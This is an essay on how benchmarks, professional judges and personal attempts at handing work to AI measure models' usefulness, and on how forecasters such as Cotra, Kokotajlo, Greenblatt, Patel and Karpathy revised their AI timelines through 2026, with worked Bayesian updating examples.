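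A 40-hour horizon divided the same way gives 24 to 60 minutes, still less than two hours. But the ratio comes from 2025 models, and models have since improved a lot at operating a computer, so the gap may have narrowed. The calculation is only a rough reason to expect trouble with long jobs on a screen.

Other clerical failures come from missing information rather than poor vision. Ho went through emails he had received and asked what would stop a model from answering them. For one about a possible job, the model had no information on whether he was interested or when he was free. For a follow-up to a conversation, it had no record of what the two people had said. These replies take minutes to write, but even a model with perfect vision and a time horizon of a year would need those details from him.

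### Professionals as judges

A program can't mark a legal memo or a sales presentation, so tests of office work need judges who know the work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those occupations. Output met the basic standard if the worker could use it without edits. On tasks that take people three to four hours, models met this standard about 50% of the time in mid-2024 and about 65% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will meet it 80 to 95% of the time on most such tasks by 2029. Similar rates at a higher standard of quality would take several more years.

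METR's best horizon in mid-2024 was under an hour, so the task length at the 50% mark differs greatly between the two tests. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A three-hour written task can be mostly typing, which a model does in a minute, while a three-hour programming task usually has several steps that all have to work. MIT FutureTech also found that success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. If that is right, models improve a little on nearly everything at once, and a person repeating a failed attempt should expect the share of usable drafts to rise slowly over several generations of models, without jumping when the horizon passes the length of the task.

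OpenAI's GDPval uses more realistic material. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the files needed to do them. Another expert in the same field compares the model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional in 70.9% of comparisons and had reached parity with experts on work that takes about seven hours.

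The Remote Labor Index gave the same model 2.5%.

### One project in forty

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, built the index from 240 projects that experienced Upwork freelancers had completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and had a median price of $200. The model receives the client's brief and files. Three trained reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

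*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. GPT-5.2 later equalled it by passing six of 240 projects. GDPval and the index both measure whether a model's work is at least as good as a professional's, so that standard doesn't explain the difference between 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index.

The freelancers' projects are longer, but that probably isn't why models do badly on them. When the Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken people, it found that models did no worse on the long ones. Models still can't do some work that takes a professional little time, such as transcribing music or playing through a game to find faults, but they finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The Center doesn't report a time horizon because the curve METR fits would have almost no slope.

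The kind of work matters much more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, architectural plans, animation or sound, which the AI has to produce with professional software, often relying on vision. At launch, the few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data. A sample of freelance work with more reports and fewer architectural designs would have given a higher success rate.

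Freelance projects can also fail in more ways than a memo, which rarely has to match a set of other files. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures involved poor quality, and many had more basic faults: 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. In 14.8%, the parts didn't agree with one another, as when a house changed shape between two views.

GDPval's experts don't know which version is the model's, whereas the index's reviewers do, because they use the freelancer's work as the reference. This knowledge may make the reviewers stricter, but it may also make them more accurate, since they know where to look for faults. Their task is also closer to how a client or an editor reads a draft from a machine.

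GDPval is the more relevant test for someone whose finished work is a document, but 70.9% is a poor estimate of how often she could send the document out. A draft can beat a professional's in a comparison and still contain an error she won't put her name to. On Epoch AI's tasks, which were mostly research and writing, Hong and colleagues found that models newer than GPT-5.2 produced nothing the organisation would have accepted unrevised.

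#### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that reviewers could judge before the US government restricted access to the model. The leaderboard now lists 15.8%, equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects. The July results don't include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, so the best current model may well do better.

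Some of the rise may come from changes to the agents' set-up. At launch, agents could spend $30 on each project. In July they had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety did not publish a result for an older model in the new set-up, so there is no direct measure of how much the set-up contributed. But Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools and a larger budget, which was meant to cover its higher prices.

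Even 15.8% would not justify handing over projects at random. An attempt at the median project, priced at $200, has an expected value of about $32 (0.158 × $200), before counting the time spent checking it. If the attempt costs more than that, the client would do better to hire the freelancer directly. A client who gives the model only the kinds of project it does well could benefit much sooner, and most people who hand over work choose this way.

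Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost up to $36,000, and then people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them. It adjusted the judge until its pass rate on four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human reviewers | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
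| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But a judge has to use the 3D software properly to notice that an attractive image doesn't match the 3D model behind it, and AI judges are weak at this for the same reason that AI workers are. This is a reason for caution about every success rate that depends on a model's verdict, including the 76% that Anthropic reported for its staff's most open-ended sessions, although a judge of code can at least look at test results. The AI judge's error also grew as the models improved, and an error that grows in this way can create the appearance of a trend.

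### Would the maintainer merge it?

Programming benchmarks used to check only whether the code worked. Code changes can pass such a benchmark even if they lack documentation or tests of their own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes typically lacked these in METR's first study. METR has found that models' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a model's changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. For a programmer, this is a much better guide than a pass rate on automatic tests, because it covers most of the reasons she would reject a colleague's work. With a score near one half, she still has to read every change.

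Someone who hands over a weekly report also needs it to be right every week. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

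A small error rate can cause a fall of that size. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Ho's agents similarly had trouble telling whether a menu was open. The questions are short and were chosen because a model had got them wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate reliability at work, but it shows how a single successful attempt can mislead.

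METR has begun to test judgement, which is hard to mark. For one task in its November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. With only a handful of expert opinions per model, it is difficult to tell steady improvement from more lenient scoring.

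#### Tasks that employees really assign

OpenAI and Google have published figures from work inside their own companies, and these show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with a benchmark-based estimate for the best models of 1 September 2026, a horizon of 26.7 hours at a success rate of 80%. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

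The gap is probably real, because OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But the ratio depends heavily on the 80% threshold. With *β* = 1, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of 48 minutes. If success depends less on length, with *β* = 0.5, the 50% horizon is 3.2 hours. Messy work tends to have a low *β*, because tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as a missing password or an unclear request. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. If one task in five is impossible as written, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. The 26.7-hour figure is also converted from Epoch AI's general index rather than measured on anybody's tasks.

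The internal figures, even with their faults, are still the better guide to whether a model will complete next week's assignments, because real work includes impossible and badly described tasks. For the same reason, these figures are a poor measure of what the model could do with clear instructions.

### Failures the tests now catch, and failures they miss

A few years ago, benchmarks would have missed most of the faults in Ho's three attempts. Some now mark models down for incomplete work, a wrong file, missing tests or a misread screen. The table lists the main benchmarks of this kind, from furthest to closest to a person's own work.

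| Test | Who sets the task | Who judges | What the model gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Researchers | Mostly a program | A self-contained task | Timing skilled people |
| MIT FutureTech | Researchers, from official job descriptions | Workers in the occupation | A written request | Over 17,000 evaluations |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals | Other professionals, without knowing whose work it is | The files for the task | About $700,000 of expert time, by Ho's estimate |
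| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers, from past paid work | Three trained reviewers | A client's brief and files | Up to $150 per project, plus reviewers |
| Hong and colleagues | The employer | The employer | About as much as a new hire | Staff time |
| Ho's self-delegation | The worker | The worker | Whatever the worker thinks to supply | Under an hour per task |

Every test above the last row excludes conversation between the model and a person. METR has no tasks that involve such back-and-forth. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with the client or take a long time to judge. Hong and colleagues allowed no human help, though Ho did. Leaving out human comments can make a model look worse than it would in an office, but it can also hide a weakness. Claude, for example, kept introducing new faults into Ho's article as it fixed the old ones.

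The tests also leave out preferences that nobody has written down. A brief for strangers has to state what the client wants, which removes much of what makes Patel's transcripts difficult. He complained that the model didn't get better at his job over months, but a model that forgets everything between tasks loses no marks on these tests, because everyone starts each task afresh. A longer horizon wouldn't show that a model had overcome this problem either. METR points out that if a model had a horizon of three years, nobody could say whether that meant three years of work with a manager's usual feedback or three years alone, because nothing in the suite distinguishes the two.

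Existing methods could test this. The same client could give a model ten similar jobs in a row, correct each one as she would for a new freelancer, and let the model keep any notes. A human freelancer would do the same ten jobs for comparison. The trial would report how many corrections the tenth job needed compared with the first. If the model's count fell as fast as the freelancer's, Patel's explanation for his failure would no longer hold. If it stayed flat while scores on single jobs rose, he would have the evidence that his own hundred hours couldn't provide.

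## Updating a forecast, and how past updates have fared

Around the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, still didn't have an AI assistant that could book flights, reserve tables and shop for simple goods well enough for her to use it. She had expected to have one by then, and thought it would arrive at about the same time as models that could do half-hour programming tasks. By her estimate, models could already do some programming tasks that take experts several hours, yet she got almost no use out of AI.

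She discussed this online with Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. She argued that both of them would have treated working assistants in 2024 as evidence for shorter timelines, so the absence of such assistants had to be at least some evidence for longer ones. Kokotajlo called this reasonable, but he had never expected assistants that early. In his 2021 predictions, the age of the AI assistant began only in 2026, and he thought useful assistants would become widespread just a year or two before superintelligence. He therefore had little reason to change his forecast.

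Cotra attributed the difference to their views of how technology improves. Most people expect a product to become slightly useful to them, then very useful, long before it can transform the world. Anyone who firmly believes this should have seen the lack of AI assistants as strong evidence against superintelligence by 2027. Kokotajlo hardly believed it, and Cotra placed herself in the middle.

A failure counts against fast progress only to the extent that a forecaster's model of fast progress predicted success by that date. This rule is easy to abuse, because after any failure a forecaster can say she never expected success so soon. Kokotajlo could point to something he had written three years earlier. Someone who tries to hand her own work to AI needs a similar record, so she has good reason to write down the chance of success before the attempt as well as after it.

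### How far one result should move a forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will soon automate her kind of work ("near") and a 60% chance that it will take much longer ("far"). She tries to hand over a hard task. If automation is near, she expects the attempt to fail with probability 0.70, and if it is far, with probability 0.95. After a failure, her probability that automation is near should be

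(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.28 / 0.85 = 33%

Attempts can also fail because of the user's mistakes. If these alone cause half of all attempts to fail, regardless of what the model can do, the chance of failure rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85 if automation is near and to 0.975 if it is far. Failure is then almost as likely in either case, so it lowers her probability that automation is near only from 40% to 37%.

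How far a success should move a forecast depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Without user error, success has probability 0.30 if automation is near and 0.05 if it is far, a ratio of 6. User error halves both probabilities, to 0.15 and 0.025, so the ratio is still 6. A 40% probability that automation is near means odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

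A success justifies a large update only if it is real. If one in ten failed attempts looks like a success, the probability of an apparent success is 0.37 if automation is near and 0.145 if it is far. The ratio between them drops to about 2.6, and her forecast rises only to 63%. A few hours spent checking a success can therefore matter more than several further attempts.

| What the forecaster expected | Chance of failure if near | Chance of failure if far | Forecast after a failure | Forecast after a verified success |
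|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success by now, if automation is near | 0.30 | 0.95 | 17% | 90% |
| Probably a failure either way | 0.70 | 0.95 | 33% | 80% |
| The same, with half of attempts failing through the user's fault | 0.85 | 0.975 | 37% | 80% |
| No success for years, even if automation is near | 0.95 | 0.99 | 39% | 77% |

Kokotajlo's view of assistants in 2024 was like the bottom row. The top row fits the people Cotra had in mind, who expect useful products long before powerful ones. After the same failure, he can reasonably end up at 39% and they can reasonably end up at 17%.

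Success has a large effect on the forecast, but trying things out doesn't bias people towards short timelines. In the second row, failure happens 85% of the time and success 15%, so the average forecast after an attempt is still 40% (0.85 × 33% + 0.15 × 80%). But a forecaster who lengthens her timelines after every failure and dismisses the occasional success as a fluke will drift towards timelines that are too long.

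### Ten failures by one person

Someone who has failed ten times has less than ten times the evidence of a single failure, because she brought the same habits, the same software and usually the same model to every attempt, and the tasks probably resembled one another. If the failures were independent, she could multiply her odds by 0.70/0.95 ten times, and her 40% would fall to 3%.

In an extreme case, half of all users can never get usable work from a model, and the other half fail only when the model does. The chance that a user fails ten times in a row is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70¹⁰, or 0.51, if automation is near, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.80, if it is far. Her forecast should fall to 30% rather than 3%.

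After a hundred failures in a row, her forecast should go back up to almost exactly 40%. Even if automation is far off, a competent user would succeed about once in twenty attempts, so a hundred failures almost certainly mean that she is one of the users who can't get usable work from a model, and they are almost no evidence about AI.

Ten users who fail once each provide much better evidence than one user who fails ten times, and would bring the forecast down to 14%. But 14% is too low if they all used the same model, because they may all have run into the same weakness. After a few failures, it is more useful to hand the task to somebody else or wait for another model than to try again.

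### What changes between trials

Repeating a trial with a newer model removes much of the effect of the user's mistakes from the comparison. Someone who writes poor instructions gives them to both models, so a difference between the results comes mostly from the models. A single failure also doesn't show whether models are improving quickly, and a forecast depends heavily on that.

Two failures can even be a reason to shorten a timeline. Suppose a second attempt at Ho's article needed 20 comments, down from 40 on the first, and still wasn't good enough to publish. If the probability of such a halving is 0.6 when automation is near and 0.15 when it is far (these probabilities are again invented), the likelihood ratio is 4, and a 40% forecast that automation is near rises to 73%.

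Recording only whether AI passed or failed a task can hide progress. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate measured by the Center for AI Safety rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months, partly because of better scaffolds. Someone who had tried one random project with the best system at each date would have had an 82% chance of seeing two failures (0.975 × 0.842), and could easily have concluded that nothing had changed.

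### Patel's two bets

Patel drew on his disappointment with AI's work on podcast transcripts to make two forecasts, each with a date at which he would take an even bet. The first is 2028, for an AI that does his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. The second is 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. His example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his taste and his audience as well as a human editor would.

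Patel chose the tax job because two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him that an AI would manage something like it by the end of 2026. He doubted this for several reasons. A model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job correctly, which slows training. Developers also have far less data on people using computers than they have text. And ideas that seem simple in hindsight had taken years to get working.

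The replies were mostly about how much of this followed from Patel's failed attempts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought both dates were too late. He pointed out that a tax return breaks down into short steps, such as finding a menu or reading a receipt, which a person or another AI can check one by one. He also thought Patel had put very little work into his tools compared with what it takes to train an employee.

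Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay and expected dramatic change at around the same time as Patel. But he thought that some extra training on Patel's examples would probably fix the problems with the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy for customers to do. He thought most useful tasks were limited by something other than models' inability to learn on the job. In software, for instance, they were bad at working independently or got confused. If he was right, Patel's explanation was plausible for his own case, but he applied it too widely.

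Kokotajlo broadly accepted Patel's date for AI doing taxes but gave even odds that models would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date for that. He expected AI to be automating programming by then and speeding up the research needed for such learning. On this view, early success with taxes should also mean an earlier date for learning on the job.

Neither of Patel's bets has come due, but the Anthropic researchers' forecast has less than four weeks left. The best evidence about the tax job comes from tests of models that can operate a computer. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. If a tax return consisted of ten tasks of that difficulty and the agent couldn't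 recover from a mistake, it would succeed about 4% of the time (0.726¹⁰). Agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true rate should be higher, but nobody seems to have published a trial on a whole small business's taxes.

Patel's diagnosis about learning from experience has held up better than many of his critics expected. *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, on a benchmark Epoch AI had made to test this. In December 2025, Patel had also pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this would be pointless if they were close to a model that could learn like a person. That is a fair reason to doubt that they were close, though a company might also pay for such training to have something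 to sell in the meantime.

### Karpathy's change of mind

Karpathy told Patel in an October 2025 interview that he wanted an agent he could treat like an employee or an intern, and that the existing ones "just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't retain what people told them. He expected fixing all this to take about a decade. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the main passages in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025).

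Part of his evidence was that coding agents had been no help when he tried using them to write nanochat, a small, complete imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. The agents were good at routine code, but they kept misunderstanding his because he did things in unusual ways. For example, he had written his own version of a standard routine for spreading training over several processors, and the agents kept trying to use the standard one.

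Willison agreed that agents could not replace employees in 2025, but said coding agents that ran tools and checked the results were already very good. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought a decade was far too long. He considered nanochat an unusually hard test and presumed Karpathy's standards were very high. He still accepted the failure as evidence for longer timelines. That seems right, because original code matters a great deal if AI is to speed up AI research.

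Within about two months, Karpathy was saying he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, and he was taking on projects he would previously have thought not worth the effort. In February, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quoted him as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In a later talk, quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he told people who had formed their opinion of AI the year before that they "had to look again".

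His October report may well have been accurate, but his inference from what agents lacked to how long they would take to become useful was weak. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours found no progress in those months on continual learning or the other obstacles sceptics had named. Wiblin thinks agents became useful because more data and computing power made models less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long job, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it.

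The way errors compound over a long job would explain how steady progress could change so many opinions in a few weeks. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake 13% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it does so 61% of the time. A user would see the agent go from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time, although its error rate per step had only fallen by a factor of four.

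Karpathy predicted that agents able to do an employee's whole job would take a decade. His later reversal was about programming, so that prediction hasn't been proved wrong. But people who quoted him in October as evidence that agents would stay useless for programming were wrong almost immediately.

### Ho's forecasts, just before their deadline

In February, Epoch AI published Ho's estimates of the probability that a model would succeed at each of three tasks by the end of 2026: rebuilding the GATE website (10%), writing his article (5%), and moving an article to Substack and Epoch AI's website (10%). Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tasks on late-2026 models. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's larger trial, whose tasks include designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. No model met the standard for employees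 in Hong's November follow-up either.

This supports Ho's low figure for the article, as does a problem with graphics that Hong and colleagues described. Graphics had also caused trouble in Ho's attempt. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from, but it put so much into one graph that its point was no longer clear. A designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The website is the task most worth trying again. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement. Ho had also assumed that time horizons would reach about a day by December, but METR's results in November put them at about a working week. He guessed that the website would take a person several days, so by his own reasoning the figure would now be well above 10%.

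If all three tasks remain unsolved on 31 December, that will be only weak evidence that Ho is a good forecaster. Assuming the tasks are independent, his forecasts imply a 77% chance of three failures (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). For a forecaster who gave each task a 30% chance of being solved, the figure would be 34%. The result would therefore favour Ho over that forecaster by only about 2.2 to 1.

### Cotra's revisions

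Cotra has admitted several times that she underestimated AI. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, she said that models were improving at tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She had thought models would take two to three years to master a set of agent tests she had funded, but revised this to 12 to 18 months. Her timelines became much shorter despite the missing assistants.

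In January 2026, she forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In March, on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

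Most of the January error came from her choice of trend. She started from a horizon of about five hours and a long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which gave just under 20 hours, and then added a little in case progress had sped up. Redwood Research put the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, which gives about 54 hours from the same starting point. If the working week in METR's November results means 40 hours, the horizon in November was at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess. METR's measurements at these lengths are too uncertain to show which forecast will be closer.

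Cotra also questioned whether the horizon is still a meaningful measure for such long tasks, for much the same reason as the reader who objected to Greenblatt's long horizons. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

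In August, she scored ten more forecasts that she had made in January. In each of five fields, she had picked one task that she thought AI was 80% likely to be able to do by the end of the year and a harder one that she thought was 20% likely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the results as of 13 August.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Status | Task with a 20% chance | Status |
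|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's first 50 hours at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Four-minute story without obvious visual faults | Close | Ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not done |
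| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities were right, she should expect AI to succeed at five of the ten by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), and at about three by mid-August if the successes came at an even pace. AI had succeeded at four, counting the two doubtful successes. This fits her estimate that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the difference would disappear if one of the four were judged a failure.

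The results by field are more informative than the total. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, while progress in logistics was only roughly on track. She found no documented case of an AI organising a child's party from start to finish, although every component seemed to exist. An agent could perhaps do it if somebody spent more time and money on the scaffold than a party would justify. A parent who tried and failed to delegate a party to AI would have learned much more about current products than about the models.

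Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She chose not to raise her probabilities for more extreme events automatically just because these milestones had come early. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated during 2026, and some other forecasters told her that seemed a bit high. In March, after more than quadrupling her forecast for the time horizon, she still thought 10% was about right.

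### Greenblatt's near doubling

Greenblatt's revision in spring 2026 relied more heavily on his own attempts to hand work to AI. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He had watched a model do months of useful work in a few runs, which seems like a success that should move a forecast by more.

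But those successes came on software that the model could test for itself, and most AI research isn't like that. It often needs costly experiments, or good judgement about which ones to run and what the results mean. Greenblatt thought models' judgement was improving considerably more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He had also expected models to do fairly well on easily checked software, and was surprised only that they did so much better than that.

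His own trials were only part of the evidence. Redwood Research also lists the fast doubling of time horizons in 2025, the C compiler that Claude wrote, some results in computer security, and unpublished work by METR and Epoch AI. He had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect the opposite. He warned that his new probabilities could change with more thought.

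Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, have since tested part of what he forecast. They asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

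Few people who think AI research might be automated by the end of 2028 would have expected success in October 2026. As a rough illustration, if this failure had a probability of 0.85 given automation by the end of 2028 and 0.95 otherwise, Greenblatt's estimate of about 29% would fall to 27%.

Comparing his figure with Cotra's is risky. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people with timelines of a few years, a different definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defines full automation as the point when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. A forecaster who changes the threshold between two forecasts can seem to have changed her mind about AI when she hasn't.

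### How forecasts from benchmarks did

Over the same period, people who extrapolated benchmarks mostly predicted too little progress. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is one example. She also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 169 at the end of 2026. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Fable 5.2, which was also above the earlier trend for reasoning models. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a change to the index's method on 4 November, which may explain part of the gap between the forecast and the reported score.

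These misses were small compared with the swings in opinion. According to 80,000 Hours, the index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and it showed no slump in autumn 2025, when many people thought AI had stalled. Wiblin was preparing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it. Someone who extrapolated the index's trend would have forecast better than someone who followed opinion.

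Sales also grew faster than Cotra expected. She forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning at a rate of $110 billion a year in December 2026, but Wiblin reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion. Customers' spending is evidence that progress in 2026 was not confined to tests.

People have also expected too much, usually when they forecast everyday usefulness rather than test scores. The assistants Cotra predicted arrived later than she expected. She has noted that some employees of AI companies predicted that AGI would arrive between 2020 and 2025. The Anthropic researchers' prediction of a tax agent will probably also prove too early, unless somebody demonstrates one this month.

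The two groups were mostly forecasting different things, so it would be unfair to conclude that benchmarks are better evidence than self-delegation. Cotra used benchmark scores to predict later scores, while Ho predicted whether he would use a model's work. On that question, his pessimism has so far been more accurate than a reader of the time-horizon chart would have guessed.

### Five forecasters in an unusual year

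The five main forecasters in this record influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Karpathy gave his October view on Patel's podcast. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Cotra said she deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and people like him, because they had far more practice with the best models and she didn't use AI regularly in her work.

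These forecasters are also included because they wrote down their views and, in most cases, because they publicly changed their minds. A lawyer who tried a model in 2025, kept her timelines and turned out to be right would have had nothing to post. AI also improved unusually fast in these months, which made almost every cautious forecast look bad. In a slow year, the same reasoning might have made Karpathy look wise and Cotra's upward revisions look rash.

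Ho's three short-term forecasts, Cotra's ten, and the Anthropic researchers' forecast about a tax agent all resolve on 31 December 2026. Greenblatt's forecast and the first of Patel's bets have two more years to run.
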